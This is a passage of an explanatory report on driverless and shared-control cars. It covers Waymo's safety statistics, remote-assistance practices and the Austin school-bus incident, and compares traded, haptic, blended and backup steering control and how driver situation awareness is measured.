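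The companies reported no deaths in this period, but 50 million miles are far too few to conclude much from that. At the fatal crash rate of human drivers in the same places, Waymo would have been in about one fatal crash. A fleet with that rate would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own running comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less common, a useful measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

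The new figures also settle the doubt about Austin. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there, 38 times as many as in the IIHS study, and its injury crash rate there is 84% below that of human drivers.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on how one measures the human crash rate. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they change the result considerably. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their human rate for injury crashes is only 1.49 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 55% lower than that. This comparison is unfavorable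 to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that might never appear in a police report. Waymo's rate is therefore between about half and four-fifths lower than the human rate, and no plausible choice of human rate eliminates the difference.

Critics can object that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. The IIHS study partly answers this objection, since its researchers used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. But they also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. Waymo publishes its data and is legally required to report injury crashes to NHTSA.

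The figures provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison and does not report fatal crashes separately. By the rule of three, even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the present national rate of 1.02. The national rate is only roughly comparable, since it includes country roads and freeways. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but does not prove one.

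They also do not cover other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars serious enough to count, but they could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published its mileage. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

These results also don't show how Waymo's cars would do elsewhere. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September, but the comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It still leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare.

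### An open-source system that crashes far more often

A test of another Level 4 system shows that one company's record proves little about another's. Liu and colleagues tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a detailed simulation of Mcity, a University of Michigan test site with traffic lights, roundabouts and a junction for left turns across oncoming traffic.

The first test by Liu and colleagues resembled a driving exam covering 14 skills, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed six. It collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, and in 56% of those in which an oncoming vehicle turned left in front of it. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose many dangerous cases, so these percentages do not estimate how often Autoware would collide on a real street.

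In 66% of its left turns, Autoware behaved more cautiously than almost any human driver would, yet it still collided in 2.6% of them. Since this caution did not make Autoware safe, Waymo's cars must be doing more than waiting.

The second test measured how often Autoware crashes over whole trips. Ordinary simulated traffic would produce too few dangerous moments, so the researchers made the surrounding cars misbehave more often than real drivers do. They gave each crash less weight in proportion to how much more common they had made it. This technique, called importance sampling, yields an estimate for normal traffic from far fewer miles. Autoware crashed an estimated once every 330 miles or so, about a thousand times as often as human drivers in Michigan, who crash about once every 330,000 miles.

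The simulation closely reproduced the human crash rate, with 2.93 crashes per million miles against a real figure of 3.00, so simulation error seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. Liu and colleagues do not present Autoware as a match for commercial systems such as Waymo's, but both are Level 4 designs, so a passenger or regulator can infer almost nothing from the level alone about how often a car will crash.

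### People outside the car

When a driverless car meets something that its software cannot interpret with confidence, it can request remote assistance, which is advice from a person at a distance who does not drive the car. Every major American company uses it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes the arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks, which are supposed to do something safe by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. Interiano was answering questions from Senator Edward Markey, who published the letter in one file with replies from six other companies. Waymo's reply is the most detailed. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, describes a procedure with these steps:

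1. The car comes upon an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even if it could go on by itself.
2. A computer system passes the request to a free agent with training for that kind of question. Until then, no agent has been watching the car.
3. The car continues to drive, or waits, and goes on working at the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the agent replies.
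4. Otherwise the agent answers the question or suggests a path, for instance around an obstacle. The whole exchange usually takes seconds.
5. The car's software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car put off a suggested move because a cyclist was about to enter the path.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

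The exchange is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, so the car has to brake and swerve by itself. If it loses its connection, it is supposed to find a place to pull over.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars. These cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. If the agents were driving, each would have to drive about 17 cars at once, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. This supports Waymo's main claim that its agents advise and do not drive.

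These figures don't show that the cars seldom need advice. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, for example, 70 agents could answer one for every three miles the fleet drives. Only the actual number of requests would settle the question, and Waymo treats it as a trade secret. McNamara says that requests per mile have fallen and that the raw number reveals little about the system, since the car resolves most requests unaided. The second argument would be more convincing if Waymo published the number of requests the car does not resolve unaided.

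All seven companies refused to give Markey this information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report is hostile in tone and comes from one senator, not a Senate committee, but the refusals are a matter of record. It also shows that not every company limits its remote staff to advice. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

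Markey's office emphasizes the delay in the connection. A signal between a Waymo car and an agent typically takes 150 milliseconds one way if the agent is in the United States and 250 if the agent is in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work. Other companies gave averages from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

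According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit on delay for remote advice. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about three metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds, a more realistic time for a person to look at a scene, understand it and reply. While the car is still moving, the agent's response time matters far more than the connection delay.

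A better criticism is that Waymo's agents in the Philippines may not know American road rules well enough to answer questions about American road signs or school buses. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, although Waymo says that it trains them in the American rules.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, flashing its red lights and extending two stop signs. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on this kind of road. A vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus while pupils were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that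 investigates transport accidents.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

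The car stopped correctly, then sent a human agent a question about whether there was a school bus, so its software had some reason to suspect one. The agent's answer led the car to make an illegal manoeuvre. Markey's office wonders whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The question about the licence fits the office's worries about overseas agents, but this agent was in Michigan. The bus had its signs out both before and after the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the mistake.

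The case casts more doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice. That safeguard makes sense when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the car needs help interpreting what it detects. A car asks whether the signals are active because its software is unsure, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. A more cautious design could treat some answers differently, for example by requiring a second person to agree before a car passes what may be a loading school bus. The extra wait would do little harm.

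NHTSA had already opened an investigation into similar incidents in October 2025, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin school district reported another incident on 14 January, two days after the one on East Oltorf Street. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

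Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars break the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Human drivers break them too, as five did on East Oltorf Street. Koopman's stronger argument is that either the fault had been there for years and Waymo had not noticed, or it was new in autumn 2025. If it was new, the millions of safe miles before it came from different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's crash comparison combines all versions of its software, so it cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

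None of these incidents appears in the crash statistics, because no crash occurred. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still handle one uncommon situation worse. The children getting on the bus were protected partly by luck. Austin noticed the problem largely because its buses have cameras that record passing cars, whereas reports in Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation.

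Waymo responds to concerns about remote assistance by saying that its agents provide information and the car decides. The car does control its own steering and brakes, but this made no practical difference on East Oltorf Street, because the car did what the agent's answer implied. Waymo also says that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The low crash rates therefore reflect both the cars and the remote agents, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the agents contribute.

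### Where the premise still holds

The 2018 premise that a driverless car cannot operate safely alone among human drivers is wrong as a general claim. Waymo's cars turn left through oncoming traffic, share streets with cyclists and meet pedestrians who step out without looking, and they do so with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause or suffer in the same cities. It has been enough for the cars to drive carefully, react quickly and never be drunk or tired, without needing to win every negotiation over who goes first or read a face as a person would. The general difficulty of city traffic is therefore no longer a sound argument for keeping the driver.

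The premise still holds, at least for now, where no company has a comparable record, including on snowy roads, on most freeways, in most of the countryside and for every privately owned car. A family car has no depot, mechanics or remote staff to support it. A carmaker that wanted to sell a driverless car would have to show that it stays safe with a dirty sensor and an owner who puts off repairs.

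Rare cases, such as the school buses, remain difficult even in the cities where Waymo operates. Fridman was partly right, since the company still relies on people for some of these cases. But he had in mind a person who sits in the car, watches the road and can brake at once. Waymo's agents, some as far away as the Philippines, look at the scene only after a request and cannot brake. They can help only because the car can stop and wait safely for an answer.

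IIHS and Waymo both compared driverless cars with the average human driver, whatever the car, and not with cars in which a person and a machine share the driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the partial automation people can buy involves different risks. Waymo's success shows that a human driver is not always necessary, but it does not establish how much a driver helps in a car that still needs one.

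## Four ways to divide control between driver and car

How much a driver helps depends partly on how the car combines the driver's commands with its own. In traded control, either the driver or the car drives at any given time. In haptic shared control, both turn the steering wheel together, and each can sense the other's force through it. In blending, software averages their commands. In a backup arrangement, the driver drives and the car intervenes only when a crash is likely.

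In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished between sharing control, when a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, when they take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) complain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that many researchers use "shared control" more loosely, for any imperfect automation that still needs a person. Fridman's term "shared autonomy" is just as broad. His prototype passes control back and forth, so it trades control rather than sharing it. A driver can also do both at once, trading control of speed with adaptive cruise control while sharing control of steering with a motor that helps to steer.

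An emergency shows how the four ways differ. Suppose a crate is lying in the middle of a wide, empty one-way road. The driver turns the steering wheel 20 degrees to the left, while the car's software has planned to turn it 20 degrees to the right. Either turn would miss the crate. If each degree moves the car 10 centimetres sideways by the time it reaches the crate, both turns put the middle of the car 2 metres from the middle of the crate. The crate is 1 metre wide and the car 1.8 metres, so their middles must be at least 1.4 metres apart, which takes 14 degrees of steering.

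### Taking turns

Under traded control, the car follows either the driver or the automation and ignores the other. It needs a signal for switching between them, such as a button, a tap on the brake or a pull on the steering wheel. In a simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a torque of 0.2 newton metres gave the driver complete control, about what a small apple would exert hanging from the rim of the wheel. The automation resumed once the driver's torque had stayed below this threshold for more than a second.

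Traded control works well with the crate. The driver's pull exceeds the threshold, the software gives up control, and the car passes on the left. The designer still has to make the software plan a new path when it resumes control, because its old path went around the other side.

Traded control is only as good as whoever has control at that moment. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. The car was safe until the switch gave this driver complete control.

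The opposite failure occurs when a driver should take over but does not. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study in which the car's sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Every driver who had been letting the automation steer went off the road, while those using haptic shared control stayed in their lane. Drivers can also lose track of the system's mode and believe it is steering when it has switched itself off.

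### Steering together through the wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies a guiding torque to the steering wheel while the driver's hands stay on it. The two torques add up, and the front wheels follow the angle at which the steering wheel settles. The simplest rule for the motor is

T = K × (C − W)

where T is the guiding torque, C is the angle the software would choose, W is the wheel's actual angle, and K is the stiffness of the guidance. The further the wheel is from the software's angle, the harder the motor pushes. If K is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the wheel points straight ahead, the motor pulls towards its 20 degrees right with 2 newton metres.

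The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, with a stiffness S that pulls the wheel towards the driver's chosen angle D. If we ignore the force from the tyres, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

W = (S × D + K × C) / (S + K)

When the arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel settles at zero and the car hits the crate. But drivers can stiffen their arms by gripping harder and tensing their muscles. To turn the wheel the 14 degrees they need, they must make their arms about 5.7 times as stiff as the motor. The motor then resists with 3.4 newton metres, which at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel feels like holding up a little under 2 kilograms. Most adults can manage that if they react in time and do not give way to the resistance.

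The driver can therefore shift the balance of control without looking for a button, and can feel any disagreement with the car while there may still be time to resolve it. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) favour haptic control because it makes such conflicts "tangible and correctable".

Choosing K is a compromise because the formula doesn't account for whether the driver or the car is right. Stronger guidance is harder for the driver to overpower, which helps when the driver is mistaken but is a problem when the car is.

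Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, built a more elaborate version at the University of Michigan. They added a second torque that resists the driver more strongly the longer the wheel stays away from the software's angle. To reduce such conflicts, their software plans a new path every 0.3 seconds, taking the current steering angle into account. Once the driver had begun to turn left round the crate, the new path would probably go left too, and the motor would start to help. At motorway speed, however, a car travels about 10 metres between plans.

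Haptic control can help when time is short. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an earlier study in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. With haptic control, they still hit it 15.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% without it.

### Blending the two commands in software

Blending replaces the contest of forces with a calculation:

u = (1 − a) · u_driver + a · u_car

Here u is the command that reaches the front wheels, and a is the car's share of control, from 0 for the driver alone to 1 for the car alone. Papers differ on whose share the letter stands for. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the car's share, while *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the driver's.

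Blending steering angles requires steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. Marcano and colleagues point out that in a car with a mechanical link, a driver who pushes hard enough can override the car. With steer-by-wire, the designer can give the car the final decision.

An equal blend of 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right is zero, so the car goes straight into the crate. Unequal shares can also fail, because the blended command moves the car 2 − 4a metres to the left and the car hits the crate for every value of a between 0.15 and 0.85. The equation for the haptic wheel gives a similar average, with a equal to K / (S + K), but the driver can reduce the car's share by pushing the wheel harder. In a blended system without force feedback, the software can cancel half of a swerve without the driver feeling it in the steering wheel.

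Designers have several ways of setting a:

- Fixed zones: the driver has control in situations that the software classes as safe, the car has control in dangerous ones, and a preset rule mixes their commands in between.
- Smooth curves: the car's share rises gradually with a measure such as the driver's drowsiness or distraction.
- U-shaped curves: the car helps most when the driver has either very little or far too much to do.
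- Time margins: the share depends on how soon the car would hit something or leave its lane.
- Game theory: the software treats driver and car as two players, each with a cost to minimise. They may choose at the same time, one may lead while the other responds, or both may pursue a common goal.

The game-theoretic methods require a model of what the driver is trying to do, and Wang and colleagues warn that the driver and car can fail to cooperate if that model is wrong. None of these rules removes the crate problem by itself, and a smooth transfer can even cause it. If a rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.9 during the swerve, it passes through every value that leads to a collision.

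Trautman, who had described the flaw in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), traces it to an assumption that driver and car each have only one possible plan. The same failure occurred in simulated tests in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), where a robot arm hit an obstacle even with a nearly perfect human operator because the arm and the operator sometimes aimed for opposite sides of it. Blending is still one of the most widely used methods in robotics, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

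An obvious remedy is a collision guard, which makes the software ignore any unsafe command from the driver. This would protect the startled driver with the phone. It causes trouble when the driver has information the software lacks, as in Trautman's example of a car trying to merge into heavy traffic. The driver catches another driver's eye and sees that a gap will open. The software cannot find a safe enough path, so it ignores the driver and the car stays where it is.

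Trautman's own solution keeps several possible plans for the driver, the car and the surrounding traffic, and chooses the most probable combination of all three. In the crate example, the software would keep a path to the left as an option even if it rated a path to the right slightly higher. If the driver then turned left, "both go left" would become the most probable combination. Nobody knows these joint probabilities in advance, so engineers have to approximate them. Trautman also supports the driving examples with thought experiments rather than road tests.

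### A backup that steps in before a crash

A backup starts from the driver's command and changes it as little as possible:

choose the u that minimises |u − u_driver|², subject to u being safe

If the driver's command is safe, the car carries it out unchanged. In the crate example, the driver's 20 degrees left is safe, so the software drops its own plan to go right. If the driver turns only 5 degrees left, the car steers 14 degrees left, the closest safe command, and completes the swerve on the side the driver chose. If a cyclist is already on the left, the closest safe command may be to brake or go right, and the car will do the opposite of what the driver intended.

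Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, developed such a system at MIT with funding from the Toyota Research Institute. It goes through the following steps ten times a second:

1. It reads the driver's steering angle and acceleration.
2. It predicts where other road users will be over nearly nine seconds, and draws an ellipse around each one that grows as the prediction becomes less certain.
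3. It rules out any plan that leaves the road or has too high a probability of collision.
4. From the remaining plans, it picks one that stays close to the driver's command at first and then makes smooth progress along the road. The weight on the driver's command falls by 90% within half a second, because the software does not know what the driver will do next.
5. It carries out the first moment of the plan and starts again.

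In 50 simulated left turns across traffic, the researchers deliberately gave the system commands that would have caused crashes, and it had no collisions. The simulation gave the system the positions of other vehicles and usable predictions of their movements. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and a backup system cannot prevent a collision with something it has not detected.

The system can also be too cautious, which is a milder form of Trautman's frozen car problem. In another test, it allowed the car to merge in front of another vehicle when it ignored the uncertainty in its predictions, but prevented the same merge when it accounted for that uncertainty.

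Toyota's Guardian applies the same idea to steering and speed. Toyota Research Institute compares it to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot uses the stick to signal an intention and a computer keeps the aircraft within safe limits. The limits are harder to calculate for a car because they depend on everything around it as well as its own dynamics. Toyota's engineers reconstructed a three-car crash that one of their test cars had recorded on a Californian motorway, and concluded that Guardian's best response would have been to accelerate away. An automatic emergency braking system could not have done that, but a car that speeds up by itself needs more reliable perception than one that only brakes.

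The backup can turn into traded control. In a presentation reported by MIT, John Leonard showed Guardian detecting an unaware driver, taking over the driving, and later offering to give it back. While Guardian drives, the driver is a passenger, and returning control raises the same problems as any handover. Cars already on sale offer gentler assistance, such as a feature listed by Toyota (2026) that may lightly brake, accelerate or steer to help the driver keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.

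### Three arrangements in the same simulator

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared traded, haptic and backup control with the same underlying software. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a track with ten obstacles. The drivers knew that, in each run, two of the obstacles would not appear on their screen and the software would not receive the positions of another two. Under traded control, drivers pressed a button to take over, while the backup took over automatically when it predicted a collision.

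| Arrangement | Hits when both could detect the obstacle | Hits when only the car could | Hits when only the driver could | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Haptic | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Backup | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

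Every arrangement led to fewer collisions than a driver or a car alone, either of which would have hit 20% of the obstacles. But each arrangement also produced a few collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the car could detect. Neither the participants nor the software hit any of those when driving alone.

The researchers conclude that haptic control performed best overall, but its advantage over traded control is only four hits, which could easily be due to chance. Drivers also began to steer round obstacles about 0.9 metres earlier with haptic control, but at this speed that is less than a tenth of a second.

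The poor result for the backup is much clearer. With the backup, the vehicle hit more than a quarter of the obstacles that only the car could detect, significantly more than with either alternative. The steering wheel remained connected, and the researchers observed that drivers were often unwilling to let go of it. To the driver, the road looked empty and the wheel turned suddenly, so it was natural to resist. A backup therefore has to overpower the driver, disconnect the steering wheel, or give the driver a reason to yield.

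Each run lasted only about 90 seconds, and the drivers expected faults. The experiment is informative about conflicts at the steering wheel, but not about drivers who have had nothing to do for an hour.

### The Delft debate

Three researchers who worked on the question at Delft University of Technology debated traded versus haptic control in front of their students for ten years. In the published version, Joost de Winter sets out six pitfalls of automation. David Abbink then argues that haptic control is the remedy, De Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for a resolution.

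| Pitfall | What it means | Abbink's case for haptic control | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness | Drivers lose track of the traffic or of what the system is doing | They constantly feel how the car is steering | The forces can be too faint to reveal whether the system is on |
| Deskilling | Skills fade without practice | Drivers keep steering | Physical guidance can hinder the learning of movements |
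| Unbalanced workload | Boredom gives way to sudden overload | The driver's effort stays moderate | Existing systems add warnings and status lights |
| Behavioural adaptation | Drivers use the help to take more risks | It still happens, but designers can counter it | Drivers with haptic steering averaged 113.3 km/h in a simulator, against 105.7 without it |
| Misuse | Drivers trust the system too much | They can feel its limits | Serious crashes are rare, and engineers learn from them |
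| Disuse | Drivers do not use a helpful system | They can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces on the wheel annoy them |

The evidence behind the six pitfalls is uneven. Researchers have little experimental proof that automation erodes skills, because testing this would mean keeping one group of people from practising for a long time. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. This result is less reassuring for a driver who must take over at once than for someone who gets back into an ordinary car.

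Melman and colleagues describe a partial remedy for speeding, a system that reduces its steering help above the speed limit. This led drivers to settle near the limit. De Winter thinks that if speeding is the problem, the car could simply limit its own speed.

Abbink's central argument is that the car should keep the driver involved in the steering as long as the driver is responsible and must be able to intervene at any moment. Once manufacturers accept responsibility while the system is on, he considers traded control the better choice. He thinks its success in aviation is a poor guide to cars, because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually much more time to react. Waymo's record has weakened the doubts he expressed about driverless cars, but it does not affect his central argument, which is about cars that still rely on their drivers.

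De Winter answers that haptic control brings small gains in tasks that machines already do better alone. On a narrow simulated road, it reduced drivers' average distance from the middle of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. In his view, keeping a person in the loop also means that the person's errors still affect the driving.

De Winter uses another Michigan simulator study, in which the car had to steer round a pedestrian, to estimate the collisions in 1,000 such emergencies. He assumes that the software works properly in 99% of them and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates 10 collisions with automatic steering, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Automatic steering would do better even if the software failed a quarter of the time.

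This is good evidence for letting a car act alone in an emergency. The automatic steering in that study was in effect a backup, and it disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not spoil a correct manoeuvre by resisting it, as they apparently did in the test by Bhardwaj and colleagues. But the study does not settle the argument about routine driving, because it does not show whether a driver will notice that a car has begun to drift after an hour of flawless steering.

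Abbink wants to leave automatic emergency braking out of the debate for this reason, and De Winter accuses him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument, since nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts the emergency brake to keep them safe. A car could use haptic control for ordinary steering and an automatic backup for emergencies, and then both men would be right about part of the task. The three authors accept that this combination may work, but want more research on how the car should resolve conflicts and whether sudden wheel movements could injure the driver.

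Petermeijer thinks the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the car can predict its limits and give the driver plenty of warning, so traded control works well. In moderately complex traffic, the car may fail without warning, but haptic control lets the driver correct it immediately. In the most complex traffic, the driver should take over completely. Petermeijer acknowledges that this scheme is hypothetical, and a designer cannot always know in advance how complex a road will become.

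He also identifies the main gap in Abbink's case, which is that there is little evidence that physically involved drivers are also mentally involved. A driver may rest both hands on a gently moving wheel while thinking about something else. His best direct comparison is a test-track study in which the same software steered a car too close to a parked one. Drivers preferred to correct it through haptic control rather than switch it off and take over, but this does not show that they were more attentive.

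### Cars that let drivers adjust the steering

Some cars on the road already allow a limited form of shared steering. With Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, a driver can steer a little to one side of the lane without switching the system off. With the Tesla Autopilot and General Motors Super Cruise systems that IIHS tested, the same steering stops the automatic steering. A Tesla driver then has to switch it on again, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) applies the principle of shared steering in a more advanced design.

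This difference may affect how willing drivers are to intervene, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Alexandra Mueller and her colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars who regularly used the systems. The owners watched videos from behind the wheel of a car of their own make and said what they would do. In one video, the car overtook a pickup with a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane.

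Owners of cars that allow cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would pass the pickup hands-free when it was steady, and 48% less likely when it weaved. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 26% when the pickup was steady and 29% when it weaved. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would keep their hands on the wheel. These percentages are relative, so if 30% of the other owners had chosen hands-free, a 40% reduction would mean 18%.

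Each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so permission to let go of the wheel is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The difference is harder to explain because most owners believed that their system allowed cooperative steering even when it did not. Mueller suggests that, whatever drivers believe about how their system works, they may have learned from experience that they will have the nuisance of reactivating it after they intervene.

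But the drivers reported their own behavior in an online survey, and they may have described themselves as more careful than they are. People who buy a Ford or a Nissan may also differ from those who buy a Tesla or a General Motors car. A stronger test would have the same drivers use both kinds of steering in the same car and record what they do when a trailer begins to weave.

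## What situation awareness is and how it is measured in drivers

Fridman's requirement concerns what the driver knows, not only whether the driver is steering along with the car. The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American specialist in how people work with machines. It has three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating whatever matters within "a volume of time and space". For a driver in town, that is perhaps the next hundred metres and the next ten seconds.

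### From a ball to a child

Suppose a woman is driving at 50 km/h along a street lined with parked cars when a ball rolls out between two of them, 30 metres ahead. At the first level of situation awareness, she sees the ball. At the second, she understands that somebody was playing with it, probably a child she can't see yet. At the third, she expects the child to run out after it, so she brakes before she sees anyone.

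If she takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she stops after about 28 metres, just short of the gap. If she instead waits to react until the child appears, one second after the ball, she is 16 metres away and covers 14 of them before she touches the brake. She reaches the gap at about 46 km/h.

Awareness can fail at one level while the levels below it are intact. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported hospital incidents, includes Endsley's list of the ways this happens, which also applies to driving. At the first level, a van may hide the ball, dusk may make it hard to pick out, or the driver may be looking at the navigation screen. At the second, she sees the ball but mistakes it for litter blowing across the road. At the third, she knows there is a child behind the parked cars and can see the top of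 his head, but she assumes he will stay there because he is standing still. Endsley calls this last mistake over-projecting a current trend.

The levels don't always occur in order. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, point out that the higher levels also direct the lower ones. A driver who expects children near a school looks into the gaps between parked cars, and so sees the ball sooner. The perceptual cycle model, the main rival account of individual awareness, is built around this loop, in which expectations guide where people look, and what they see revises their expectations.

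### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "out of the loop" appears in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Researchers on automated driving later used it so inconsistently that a working group from universities, carmakers and government agencies in Europe, North America and Japan set out to define it. Its members disagreed even about what the loop was. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) presents the definition they settled on, which is based on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

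| | Driver follows the situation | Driver does not follow the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver controls the car | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Driver does not control the car | On the loop | Out of the loop |

To follow the situation, a driver has to pay attention and also understand how the situation, including what the car's own automation is doing, will develop. This does not always take conscious effort, since an experienced driver does it more or less automatically on a familiar street.

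The definition is wider than usual because it also covers a driver who daydreams while steering an ordinary car. Merat and colleagues treat the categories as points on a continuum. Haptic steering, for example, keeps the driver partly in the loop even while the software does most of the driving.

By this definition, a hands-free car cannot satisfy Fridman's principle of keeping the driver in the loop. While the car controls both steering and speed, the driver can at best be on the loop, and partial automation is safe only if the driver stays there. A Level 3 driver is allowed to be out of the loop, but Merat and colleagues suspect that even this driver may in practice need to stay on the loop to respond well to a takeover request. They want more research on whether people can safely move from out of the loop to in the loop without a stage in between.

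### What people mistake for awareness

A driver can watch the road and still not know what is about to happen. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) describes an experiment in which experienced and inexperienced drivers watched the same traffic scene on a screen until it went black, then answered questions about it. The experienced drivers gave more correct answers, but the difference disappeared when the last image stayed on the screen. This suggests that the inexperienced drivers could work out the answers if they had time to study the picture, which they would not have while driving.

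Hand position is an even weaker indicator of situation awareness, because a driver may be daydreaming with both hands on the wheel or following everything with both hands in her lap.

A driver must be awake to be aware of the situation, but being awake isn't enough. For example, Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which anger made drivers' situation awareness worse.

People also confuse awareness with workload, the effort that a task demands. An experienced driver may know everything that matters on a quiet street with hardly any effort. If she takes a phone call, she is working harder but probably knows less about the traffic.

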